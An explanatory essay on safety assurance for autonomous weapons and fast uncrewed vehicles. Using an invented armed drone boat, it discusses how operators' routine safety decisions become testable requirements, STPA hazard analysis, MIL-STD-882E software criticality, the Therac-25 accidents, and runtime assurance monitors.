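# Safety assurance for autonomous weapons and mobile systems when the operator no longer makes routine safety decisions

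## What operators did for safety and what changes when software takes over

Safety assurance is the work of gathering enough evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. With most military equipment, part of that confidence has come from the person at the controls. A truck driver slows down near a crowd and a gunner waits for people to clear the range, and the engineers who design the equipment can rely on them to do so. In an autonomous vehicle or weapon, software takes that person's place, so that part of the confidence has to come from another source.

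In September 2018, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the US Department of Defense, published *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), which lists ten recurring difficulties in testing such systems. The sixth is that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, both in the field and on the test range, but autonomy moves many routine safety decisions from operators to complex software. According to the paper, that software will probably still contain major bugs during developmental testing and into operational testing, when even the algorithms and training data may not be final.

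Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and changing a system, to find faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for service. A conventional truck may be new at both stages, but its driver already knows how to drive. If a prototype's throttle sticks, an experienced test driver shifts into neutral and steers for open ground. In an autonomous truck, the driving software is also a prototype, and it may well have more faults than any other part of the truck, even though it is supposed to catch them.

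Haugh and colleagues worried most about weapons, highly mobile systems and anything else that would be dangerous with an unreliable operator. A few months earlier, Haugh's two coauthors, Tate and Sparrow (2018), had written in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that test planning would now have to allow for "an incompetent or insane operator".

### What operators do unasked

Suppose an armed drone boat patrols the approaches to a naval harbour. It is eight metres long, weighs four tonnes, reaches 35 knots and carries a heavy machine gun on a powered mount.

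When the same boat has a captain and a gunner aboard, the captain slows down near moored yachts because the wake could knock someone off a ladder. She keeps well clear of dive flags, watches for kayakers low in the swell, and stops trusting the satellite position when it shows the boat on dry land. She stays at the dock if the engine sounds wrong. The gunner keeps the weapon on safe and pointed over empty water while a mechanic works on the foredeck, and he checks what lies behind the target before firing. A pilot makes the same kind of decision when he breaks off a landing because there is a vehicle on the runway. These are routine safety decisions, the everyday choices operators make, without being ordered to make each one, to keep people and property from harm.

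Drivers make many routine safety decisions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists examples for a hypothetical autonomous ground vehicle, including hearing sirens, avoiding dropped objects, watching the fuel, slowing in school zones and obeying flaggers at roadworks. The specification for an ordinary truck has no reason to mention most of these, because the driver already does them.

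The Department of Defense explains the gap in much the same way. Planners write a concept of operations, which describes how forces will use a system, around what people need to know. They leave out many assumptions because people can infer them. This was sensible when the readers were people, but software lacks the background to make those inferences, so somebody has to find the missing assumptions and write them down.

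Safety certificates leave out risks that come from the operator's decisions. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a rifle, whose certificate covers whether it will explode in the user's face, burn the user in normal operation, or send bullets anywhere except where the barrel points. It does not cover the risk that a soldier will fire at friendly troops or wedge the rifle into the hinges of a troop transport. The armed services manage those risks by screening and training people, so the rifle's designers can ignore them. For an autonomous system, designers have to build in much of what screening and training would otherwise provide.

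The requirements that move from the operator into the design are mostly prohibitions, which Tate and Sparrow call "negative requirements", and these are unusually hard to test. A skilled marksman can show that he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by doing it, but no comparable demonstration exists for "will never shoot a civilian", and armies don't attempt one for infantrymen. Tate and Sparrow accept that nobody can prove this and that the practical standard is reasonable confidence, but they think even that standard demands a new kind of evidence. Programme managers are used to tracking known risks with perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of happening. Here they would have to persuade people outside their own office that catastrophes nobody has yet identified are extremely rare.

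### Safe conduct and the decision to attack

Public argument about these weapons has mostly concerned the engagement decision, the choice to attack a particular target, rather than the operator's routine safety decisions. The legal category also depends on the engagement decision. US Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires senior officials to review such a system before formal development and again before fielding.

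*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), was an early attempt to separate accidents from targeting decisions. International talks had centred on who is accountable for a machine's choice of target. UNIDIR argued that this focus leaves out many of the ways such a machine can hurt people, including in situations where the laws of war don't apply. It counts as an accident any failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or that does harm at a time or place nobody intended. By this definition, if a drone boat heading to its patrol area runs down a ferry, that is an accident, even though it involved no decision to engage a target.

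Routine safety decisions arise in firing the gun as well as in steering the boat. Choosing to attack an approaching launch is an engagement decision, but holding fire because a deckhand has stepped in front of the barrel is a routine safety decision. The boat needs some way of making that second decision even if an officer ashore approves every target, so keeping a person in charge of engagement leaves most of the routine safety problem unsolved. Solving the routine safety problem doesn't ensure sound engagement decisions either, since a boat that never hits anything by accident may still pick the wrong target.

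US defensive systems such as Phalanx, a gun that protects ships against missiles, have used force autonomously for decades, as Hall (2017) points out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*. He thinks their record suggests a need for safeguards against civilian casualties, firing too early and hitting one's own side. But Phalanx is mounted on a ship whose crew steers and keeps people out of the gun's way, while the drone boat has no crew to do either.

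The directive would not cover an unarmed version of the boat with the same hull, speed and software. The Department of Defense recommends applying the directive's testing principles to all autonomous systems as good practice, but this recommendation does not require senior review.

### Hazard, risk and who is in control

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to death, injury or damage. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also includes occupational illness and harm to the environment in its definition, which is quoted in *System Safety* from SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers. Risk combines how bad the outcome would be with how likely it is. A fast boat near swimmers is a hazard, and the risk depends on how badly a collision would hurt a swimmer and how likely a collision is.

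Operators mostly reduce the probability that a hazard harms someone. A careful captain, for example, makes it less likely that the boat's propeller hits a swimmer, though the propeller itself is as dangerous as ever. Removing the captain therefore leaves most of the old hazards in place and changes their probabilities. Nobody has measured by how much, because nobody used to run the boat without a captain.

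"Removing the operator" can mean several things, and the Department of Defense distinguishes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" steers the machine or approves each action before the machine takes it. A person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, but does not control the system from moment to moment. When the person is "out of the loop", nobody is watching. One system can pass through all three in a single trip. An operator might steer the drone boat out of harbour by remote control and then supervise it on the way to its station, after which the radio link drops and the boat carries on alone.

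The department gives the example of a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and calls a remote operator to take it through. Testers have to check each mode of control and the handovers between them, including the case where the design expects a person to step in and nobody does. A supervisor is also not a full substitute for a driver. UNIDIR doubted that pairing people with machines would be enough to prevent accidents, partly because automation can make it hard for the person to understand what the machine is doing.

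### Why weapons and fast vehicles are the hard cases

Much software can make mistakes without hurting anyone, but weapons and fast vehicles carry enough energy to make mistakes dangerous. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the four-tonne boat carries about 650 kilojoules at 35 knots, 49 times what it carries at 5 knots. Its fuel and ammunition hold much more.

A supervisor also has little time to intervene. At 35 knots the boat covers 18 metres a second. If a supervisor needs three seconds to notice a swimmer and press a stop button, the boat travels 54 metres before it begins to slow. A heavy machine-gun round crosses 300 metres in under half a second, and nobody can stop it once it is fired. The harm is permanent, whereas someone usually has time to correct a wrong answer from an office program.

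Haugh and colleagues called this consequence "asymmetric hazard". They observed that AI's most striking successes up to 2018 had come where errors did little harm. Military systems would generally be different, because designating the wrong target, misidentifying a person, responding to a cyber attack that never took place or driving into an obstacle could do serious harm. At the time, they saw few active research programmes on applications with this kind of hazard, apart from driverless cars.

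The worse a wrongful shot is compared with a missed opportunity, the surer software must be before it fires. Let *p* be the chance that a particular shot would hit someone it shouldn't, *C* the harm from that mistake, and *M* the harm from passing up a good shot. Firing makes sense only if *pC* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*M*, so *p* must be below *M*/(*M* + *C*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, and software that is right slightly more often than not is already worth using. If a wrongful shot is 10,000 times as bad as a missed opportunity (an invented figure, and some would put it far higher), the threshold falls to about one in 10,000. At that ratio, if software chooses correctly 999 times out of 1,000, its one mistake outweighs the 999 successes about ten times over, even though the same accuracy would be excellent for sorting photographs.

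This is why a good average score is weak evidence of safety. It also explains the same IDA paper's prediction that fielding autonomous systems successfully will often mean deliberately giving up some mission capability for robustness against the worst outcomes. A drone boat that slows down whenever its camera readings are uncertain will catch fewer smugglers, but that may be the right tradeoff.

Doing nothing can sometimes be the more dangerous choice, though. If a boat packed with explosives is closing on a crowded ship, failing to fire may be the worst error available. Phalanx is meant for situations like this. Stopping can also be dangerous for a vehicle, for example in a shipping lane. The cautious choice depends on the mission, and an experienced operator used to work it out on the spot.

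### The problem as restated in 2025

The Department of Defense's guidebook of September 2025, published seven years after the IDA paper, describes the safety challenge in very similar terms, including decisions leaving operators' "hands and minds". It starts from the same logical difficulty as Tate and Sparrow, that proving safety means proving that hazards do not exist. It then adds that autonomy removes the human operator as an independent layer of protection.

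The captain's independence from the boat's systems is important. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault endangers the crewed boat once in every 1,000 hours, and that the captain fails to prevent an accident one time in 100. If her lapses have nothing to do with the boat's faults, the two rates multiply, and the boat has an accident about once in 100,000 hours. Without her, the rate returns to once in 1,000 hours unless the designers make the faults a hundred times rarer or put another safeguard in her place. Adding more software doesn't automatically restore the missing layer, because if the new program uses the same camera as the old one, glare on the water can make both fail.

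According to Hall, machines lack the common sense and general frame of reference that people use to check faulty data, so they can be deceived in ways that a person would not be. The captain who disbelieved her satellite position was making this kind of check.

When operators no longer make routine safety decisions, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The Department of Defense calls transferring operators' safety culture and knowledge into design a massive undertaking, since operators spend years acquiring them. The change is especially uncomfortable for testers, who often have to run an autonomous system before anyone fully understands its risks and are among the people standing near it when they do. It makes matters worse to fix safety failures only after they occur (which the department calls "fly-fix-fly"), to add safety monitors after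 the design is finished, or to rely on commercial or open-source software with little evidence that its safety functions work.

The department also reports that specialists surveyed at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems named safety as the most critical challenge, ahead of others such as poor data and badly written requirements. These specialists were close to the work, but their answers don't measure how often accidents happen.

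### The human record

The old arrangement, in which operators made routine safety decisions, was not particularly safe. *Military Vehicles* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, covers tactical vehicles such as tanks and trucks. It states that the Army and Marine Corps reported 3,753 non-combat accidents in fiscal years 2010 to 2019, in which 123 service members died. That is roughly one accident a day and one death a month. An average of 34 accidents a year were in the two most serious classes, according to GAO's *Why Do So Many Military Vehicles Crash Outside of Combat* (2021). The Department of Defense concedes that accidents kill several people and destroy millions of dollars' worth of equipment every year, even with highly trained operators.

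So autonomous systems should be compared with fallible people, and a system that had some accidents could still be an improvement. GAO found that driver inattention was a common cause of accidents, and software doesn't have lapses of attention. But lapses in supervision and shortfalls in training were also common causes, and those are failures of the organisation around the driver. An army that supervises its drivers badly may well supervise its drone boats badly. A single mistake can also affect many boats when the whole fleet runs the same software.

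The accident figures are counts, but comparing operators with software would require rates, such as deaths per mile or per hour of operation. The figures also record only the occasions when people failed, which biases the comparison in favour of the machines. When a captain eases the throttle because a swimmer has surfaced ahead, nobody files a report. An autonomous boat has to match those unrecorded decisions too, and accident files contain little information about them.

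## Turning the operator's safety decisions into requirements

To replace a boat's crew, engineers must turn the crew's habits into requirements that they can build to and testers can check. The armed drone boat used as an example here is invented, as are its figures. It weighs four tonnes empty and six fully loaded, and it patrols a harbour approach at up to 18 metres per second (35 knots). One supervisor ashore watches four of these boats by radio. The main software, the complex program that perceives, plans and acts, makes the routine safety decisions, and nobody has yet shown that it makes them correctly.

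### Listing what a crew would do

The analyst starts by talking through a whole patrol with a captain and a gunner who have run similar boats, asking what they watch for at each point, what they do about it and why. Manuals and training syllabuses add more entries, and accident records show where crews went wrong. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, calls for similar sources, including accident data, users' knowledge and skills, and lessons from older systems.

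The engineers will need the reasons behind the operator's decisions. The Department of Defense warns that people who write requirements often assume, without noticing, that a machine must do a job the way a person does it. For example, a captain may stand up to see over the bow as the boat accelerates, but the drone boat only needs a clear view ahead, which a camera on a mast can provide.

Even a careful list will have gaps, because skilled people leave out what they no longer notice themselves doing. The captain may say that she "keeps an eye on" kayakers but be unable to explain how she knows that one is about to turn. Many of her decisions also depend on circumstances, so a requirement about slowing down has to cover both a swimmer nearby, when it is right, and a container ship bearing down, when it is wrong.

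A crew also cannot describe hazards that arise only because nobody is aboard. For example, teenagers might climb onto an empty boat at anchor, or two drone boats might each avoid the same ferry by turning into the other's path.

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) provides a partial check on the crew's list. It gives five example accidents for uncrewed systems (abnormal operation, inadvertent firing, firing at unintended targets, damage from the system's own weapon, and collision) and possible causes, such as lost communications and unexpected contact with people. If the crew's list has nothing under one of these headings, the analyst has probably missed something. But the headings are too broad to reveal more specific omissions, such as a missing entry about kayakers.

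### How a command becomes unsafe

The crew's list mostly describes how the boat should behave. Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find out how it could fail to behave that way. STPA treats safety as a control problem, since an accident can happen without a broken part if a working controller gives a command that is wrong for the situation. The Department of Defense recommends STPA for autonomous systems and follows the four steps in Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook.

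The analysis begins with losses, which can be anything the people concerned value. For the boat, these include the death or injury of anyone it isn't meant to harm, damage to property, loss of the boat and failure of the patrol. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to those losses. Three of them are:

- The boat is moving too fast to stop short of a person or vessel.
- The gun is able to fire while someone who should be safe is in front of it.
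- The boat is adrift where ships pass.

Each hazard implies a constraint on the whole system. For example, the boat must always be able to stop short of people and vessels.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The supervisor sends each boat a patrol area, a speed cap, permission to arm the gun and, if necessary, an order to stop. The main software turns these into commands for the engine, steering and gun mount. Those parts, along with the cameras and radar, report their condition to the software, which sends a summary to the supervisor. The supervisor has four such summaries on screen. Drawing the diagram can expose missing links, and in this one a mechanic at the dock gets no information about whether the gun is safe.

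In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for "apply throttle" and "arm gun". Arming means connecting the firing circuit. The engagement decision is separate and comes later, if at all.

| How the command is unsafe | Apply throttle | Arm gun |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The boat drifts into the path of a ship | The gun stays disarmed while a boat full of explosives closes on a ferry |
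| The software gives it | The boat accelerates towards a swimmer | The gun becomes live while a mechanic is on the foredeck |
| The software gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The boat pulls away before the dock crew has cast off the lines | The gun becomes live before the barrel has turned away from the harbour |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The boat keeps accelerating after a kayak appears, or loses power halfway across a shipping channel | The gun is still live when the boat returns to the dock, or disarms in the middle of an authorised defence |

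The last step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain why the software might give each unsafe command. For example, the boat might accelerate towards a swimmer because glare hid her from the camera. In a second scenario, a wave may have covered her head for two seconds, after which the tracking program deleted her track and the planning program treated the water as empty. In a third, the supervisor may have raised the speed cap for a chase an hour earlier and then turned their attention to another boat. Every component works as its designers intended in the second and third scenarios, so a search for broken parts would not reveal either cause.

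The gun still live at the dock has different causes. A relay may have stuck closed while the supervisor's screen shows "safe", because it displays the last command sent rather than the relay's position. Or two supervisors may have changed shifts, each believing the other had disarmed the gun.

There is some evidence that this kind of analysis finds problems that other reviews miss. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun test flights. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the person and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe was possibly unsafe.

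This is one case with no comparison group. A careful review using another method might have found many of the same issues, and nobody knows how many of them would have caused an accident. STPA's results also depend heavily on who does the analysis and don't include probabilities. Still, 50 issues is a lot to find after the official reviews.

### Requirements that a tester can check

Engineers now have to write a requirement for each unsafe command, and they can specify too much or too little. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers who specify too much may write contradictory requirements that the arm shall not touch objects and that it shall grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the list will omit something. Engineers who specify too little may remove the behaviour from the specification as untestable,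 which leaves the designer with little to work from.

For the throttle, a better requirement is that the boat must always be able to stop at least a set distance short of the nearest person it might not yet have seen. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the time the software takes to react, *a* the braking deceleration, *d* the distance at which the sensors can reliably detect a swimmer, and *m* the safety margin. Then:

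*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d* − *m*

Suppose the software reacts in half a second, the boat slows by 2 metres per second every second, and the margin is 10 metres. If the sensors can detect a swimmer at 100 metres, the boat may travel at its full speed of 18 metres per second, since it needs 9 metres to react and 81 to brake. If spray cuts the detection distance to 30 metres, the limit falls to 8 metres per second. A tester can float a dummy and measure how far away the boat stops. The rule is also simple enough for runtime assurance, in which a separately verified monitor takes control when the main software is about to break a safety limit.

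Most of the captain's judgement is now in the value of *d*, because the boat has to estimate how well its sensors can see at each moment. If the estimate is too high, the boat can follow the rule exactly and still hit someone.

Other requirements follow from the table and the causal scenarios:

- The engine stays in neutral until sensors confirm that all mooring and tow lines are off. A real US Navy drone boat has accelerated while under tow.
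- When the boat loses track of a person in the water, it assumes for at least 60 seconds that the person is still nearby.
- The firing circuit stays open unless the boat is inside its patrol area, nobody who should be safe is in front of the gun, and the supervisor's permission is less than two minutes old.
- The "armed" display takes its reading from the switch itself.

A tester can try to violate the gun requirements at the dock, with the ammunition removed. But under the third requirement, an attacker who jams the radio can make the permission expire and keep the gun disarmed, which is the failure in the table's first row. Analysts can use STPA to find this conflict, but people with the authority to resolve it must decide how. By choosing this design, they accept that the boat will sometimes fail to defend the ferry.

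Some hazards don't need a software requirement. A steel stop on the gun mount can keep the barrel from pointing at the foredeck, and a waterjet has no exposed propeller. MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards by effectiveness, from designs that eliminate the hazard down to signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A trained crew was therefore already among the weakest safeguards. The standard advises against relying on that last group alone where an accident could kill or seriously injure someone.

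### Grading the software

Engineers can't examine every line of a large program with equal care, so they need to know which functions deserve the most work. For hardware, they would estimate the probability of failure. MIL-STD-882E rejects this approach for software, on the grounds that the probability is hard to determine and can't be derived from past records. It instead bases the choice on how much control a function has over the hardware and how bad the resulting accident could be.

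It defines four levels of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. Critical accidents include those that could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. Marginal ones cost someone at least a day's work, and negligible ones are milder still. Severity combines with five software control categories to give a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

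| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything else to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: needs another controller to complete its command, and has redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
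| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in the directive on autonomous weapons. It describes the control a single software function has, whether or not that function involves targets.

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum analysis and testing required. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. If a programme skips the work for index 1, the software's contribution counts as a high risk under the standard, and the programme manager must either fund work to reduce that risk or submit it for formal acceptance.

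Removing the operator can change a function's category even if nobody changes the code. For example, a program might mark possible swimmers on a screen. On a crewed boat, the captain is also watching the water, so a safety engineer might put the program in category 4. Because a missed swimmer could die, the index is then 3. A stricter engineer might choose category 3, which gives an index of 2. On the drone boat, the same program controls whether the throttle closes, so it belongs in category 1 or 2, either of which gives an index of 1.

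Whether it belongs in category 1 or 2 depends partly on whether the supervisor has time to act. At full speed, the boat travels 54 metres during her three-second response and another 81 while stopping. The total of 135 metres exceeds the 100 metres at which the sensors detect swimmers, so she can't count as a safeguard at that speed. At 8 metres per second the total falls to 40 metres, so she might, provided she is looking at the right boat. But where someone could die, categories 1 and 2 have the same index, so putting her or an independent monitor in a position to intervene doesn't reduce the required work.

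In practice, programmes need more detailed instructions than this. Under the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), they break the system into functions, record what happens when each one fails, and assign an index to each software function. Engineers then label every safety requirement and trace it from the hazard through the design to the code. The contract has to name all these tasks because, according to the guide, the safety programme is otherwise likely to fall short.

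The grading determines how thoroughly people look for faults, and according to the standard, the matrix is not an assessment of risk. A program that has been through every index 1 task may still fail to detect swimmers.

### An old standard and learned software

The US military published MIL-STD-882E in May 2012, before neural networks became the usual way to recognise objects in camera images, and it sets no tasks specific to machine learning. In their paper *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) link the standard's first amendment, Change 1 of September 2023, to the Department of Defense's plan for reducing civilian harm. The standard now distinguishes harm to civilians from harm to combatants, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes is unusual compared with car and industrial standards.

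DeLuca and Vega report that by October 2024 a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that an edition F could follow if the department approved a revision, with a G after that. But GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current version, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites edition E.

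The standard's age is a practical problem because index 1 calls for code analysis. In ordinary software, an engineer can read the lines that determine when to close the throttle. A neural network's code mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Those numbers come from training images and determine what the network recognises, so reading the code reveals little about whether the network will mistake a swimmer's head for a buoy. The US Department of Defense acknowledged in 2021 that a machine-learned function may have no software specification to check it against.

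DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), an Army aviation briefing, criticised the lack of detailed guidance. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, argue that AI and machine learning components need a specialised safety process in addition to the existing ones. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* explicitly covers learning algorithms in autonomous systems.

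A US programme can adapt its level-of-rigour tasks if the buyer and the developer both approve. For the drone boat, it could add a check that the training images include swimmers at dusk, in rain and among whitecaps. This is sensible, but it leaves each programme to decide what evidence to require for a neural network.

### A test certificate, a driving licence and a third category

In British military practice, equipment authorities show that a machine is "safe to operate" using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Training authorities prepare people to "operate safely", and commanding officers make sure they do. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University, compares this division to the rules for British roads, where the car needs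 a test certificate and the driver needs a licence.

The drone boat's hull and engine could pass the equipment test, but the boat has no driver to take the driving test. Its main software does the driver's job, and neither authority is equipped to examine it. Training authorities know how to teach people but have no experience of checking training data. Equipment authorities' methods for certifying software don't suit a program whose decisions they can't predict. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose adding a third category, "safe to operate itself safely".

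Their process begins before anyone buys the system, when the organisation sets its top-level requirements and agrees on terms and governance. The organisation then maps the requirements in their wider setting and assesses the risks before deciding whether to go ahead and whether the system needs to be autonomous, given the cost. Assurance covers the individual computations, the training data, the other systems and people nearby, and the system's wider effects on communities. A system that passes gets only interim accreditation for a particular environment, which for the drone boat would be one harbour. It earns full accreditation through a long record of reliable service, and the authorities can withdraw it at any time.

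The model is hypothetical, and in 2024 Spayne and colleagues were still checking it through interviews. The probation is also awkward, because the boat has to build up its record among real ferries and swimmers before anyone has fully shown it to be safe. The researchers expect that some autonomous systems will never qualify, and they called buying autonomous systems as a general rule "unviable at this time". They blame much of this on cost but give no figures.

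The American precepts of 2021 stay closer to existing practice. The US Department of Defense holds that the basic techniques of safety analysis are the same with or without a crew, and it adds 36 recommendations to MIL-STD-882E, of which nine cover programme management, 12 cover operation and 15 cover design. Several would be familiar to a good gunner. People should treat the system as unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state, and they should load and energise weapons as late as possible. The system should be unable to fire into its own structure. Another precept allows the software to select and engage only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance.

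The precepts are meant to guide designs without dictating them, so most are too general to test. One is that the system should have an abort function that puts it into a safe state, the condition it should be in when something goes wrong. But the safe state depends on what the system is doing. Stopping the drone boat and disarming its gun is safe in a quiet anchorage but dangerous in a shipping channel. A testable requirement might be that, on an abort in the channel, the boat disarms the gun and moves to the nearest marked waiting area at no more than 3 metres per second. A programme may depart from a precept, but it should document its reasons, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should review them.

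The two approaches conflict most over learning. The British model feeds data from live operations back into training so that the system improves in the environment where it works. Under the US precepts, newly learned behaviour must not affect safety functions until someone has validated it, and changes to the decision logic cancel any earlier validation. If the boat's swimmer detector learns from a month of patrols, the programme can't rely on the old version's good record alone to show that the new version is safe. The US rule is safer, but it makes it much harder to build the long record that full accreditation requires. Apart from learning, a programme could reasonably use both approaches, with the precepts as a checklist before launch and the probation as a test of judgement that no checklist covers.

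### Judgement that nobody can write down

The main objection to this work is that a crew's judgement can't be fully specified. The captain notices that a fishing boat is behaving oddly and gives it more room, but no requirement could list everything that might strike her as odd. The Department of Defense largely agrees, saying that people writing requirements effectively can't know every situation a system will meet. Developers can train a neural network on examples of good seamanship instead of writing rules, but then testers have no rules to test it against.

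Programmes usually respond by giving the boat fewer situations to judge. Its operating limits are the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which someone has shown it to be safe, and these limits can start very narrow. The boat might patrol only in daylight, in waves under half a metre, inside a buoyed area closed to swimmers and pleasure craft, and at no more than 8 metres per second. Many entries on the captain's list then become rare, and the engineers can concentrate on the rest. As evidence accumulates, the programme can widen the limits one at a time.

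Restricting the operating conditions is a good approach for a first deployment, but it makes the system less useful. At a limit of 8 metres per second, a three-kilometre run takes more than six minutes, compared with under three at full speed, so a fast smuggler can get past. Limiting operation to daylight would also exclude the hours smugglers prefer. An enemy who learns the limits will attack outside them, and a commander under attack will want to ignore them. According to the Department of Defense, restricting the conditions may still not produce adequate requirements.

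The limits also create requirements. Swimmers ignore buoys, so the boat still needs a way to detect swimmers and stop. It also has to notice when it is about to leave its limits, which is another judgement the captain used to make. If fog comes in, the boat may have to recognise it using cameras that the fog is obscuring.

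## Safeguards that do not depend on the main software

Until someone shows that the drone boat's main software is safe, its engineers have to plan for it to do the wrong thing. They need to add a second part that can prevent harm whatever the main software commands. This part has to be small enough for people to check completely, and separate enough that a fault in the main software can't also disable it. It might be a short program on its own computer, a relay in the firing circuit or a steel block beside the gun.

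The Therac-25, a radiation machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built to treat cancer, is the best-known example of what can happen without such a part. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent a dangerous action unless some condition holds. They cut off the beam if parts of the machine were in the wrong position. The Therac-25's designers left out most of these interlocks and relied on software instead.

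The Therac-25's software had at least two dangerous faults. If an operator chose the wrong treatment and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the machine could fire a beam far too strong for the equipment in its path. The other fault was in a one-byte counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a position check. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported in 1993 that the Therac-20's software also contained the first fault. On that machine, the interlocks blew fuses when the fault occurred, and operators treated the blown fuses as a nuisance.

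### How runtime assurance works

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version of runtime assurance in the 1990s and called it Simplex. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them.

ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies the same idea to aircraft. An aircraft may use a complex function that nobody can fully predict, including one that adapts, as long as a safety monitor and at least one predictable recovery function keep the aircraft's behaviour within bounds. The standard calls the monitor and recovery functions "pedigreed", meaning roughly that there is good evidence they work, and does not require such evidence for the complex function. The US Department of Defense cites the 2017 edition as an example for uncrewed systems in general.

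On the drone boat, the monitor could be a small computer wired between the main software and the engine and steering controls. Suppose it only has to keep the boat out of a swimming area whose edge is marked on a stored chart. The monitor gets the boat's position, speed and heading from its own satellite receiver, speed sensor and compass. Engineers can trust these sensors if they know how large the errors can be and how to detect a failure.

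Several times a second, the monitor calculates whether the fallback controller could still stop the boat short of the line. The main software stays in control until there is no room to spare. The monitor then disconnects it and connects the fallback controller, which closes the throttle, reverses the waterjet and holds the boat straight until it stops. The fallback controller only needs to stop the boat and can't patrol or chase anyone. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference in capability fundamental to Simplex, because a fallback controller that had to match the main software would be just as hard to verify.

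If the monitor returned control to the main software as soon as the boat had slowed a little, the software might speed the boat up again and trigger another takeover. To prevent this, the monitor can require a wider margin and wait several seconds before it returns control. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports a similar problem in field tests of a small drone, which switched rapidly between computer control and landing until a person recovered it manually.

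The monitor checks what the boat is about to do, regardless of how the main software chose that action, so it can work with any version of that software. This is especially useful during developmental testing, when the main software may change every week. According to the Department of Defense, runtime assurance also lets testers explore a system's behaviour more aggressively, because they have a reliable way to recover the vehicle when an experiment goes wrong.

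### How early the monitor has to act

The monitor has to take over while the boat still has room to stop before the line. For a boat heading straight for the line, the distance needed is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, as in the main software's requirement, except that *t* is now the delay before the fallback controller begins to brake. At 18 metres per second, with a 2-second delay and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the boat covers 36 metres before it begins to slow and another 108 while stopping, so the monitor has to act at least 144 metres from the line.

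The requirement for the main software assumed a half-second reaction and stronger braking, which gave a stopping distance of 90 metres. The monitor needs more pessimistic figures because it takes over after something has gone wrong. Its 2-second reaction time has to cover reading the sensors, confirming the readings, switching controllers and reversing the jet. A following sea may also weaken the braking.

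Even 144 metres assumes perfect measurements and a boat with no load. Each row of this table adds one more problem to those above it:

| Assumption added | Distance before braking (metres) | Distance while braking (metres) | Allowance for position error (metres) | Total (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 108 | 0 | 144 |
| The speed reading may be 1 metre per second too low | 38 | 120 | 0 | 158 |
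| The position may be wrong by 10 metres | 38 | 120 | 10 | 168 |
| A slow data link adds 1 second to the delay | 57 | 120 | 10 | 187 |
| The boat weighs six tonnes instead of four | 57 | 181 | 10 | 248 |

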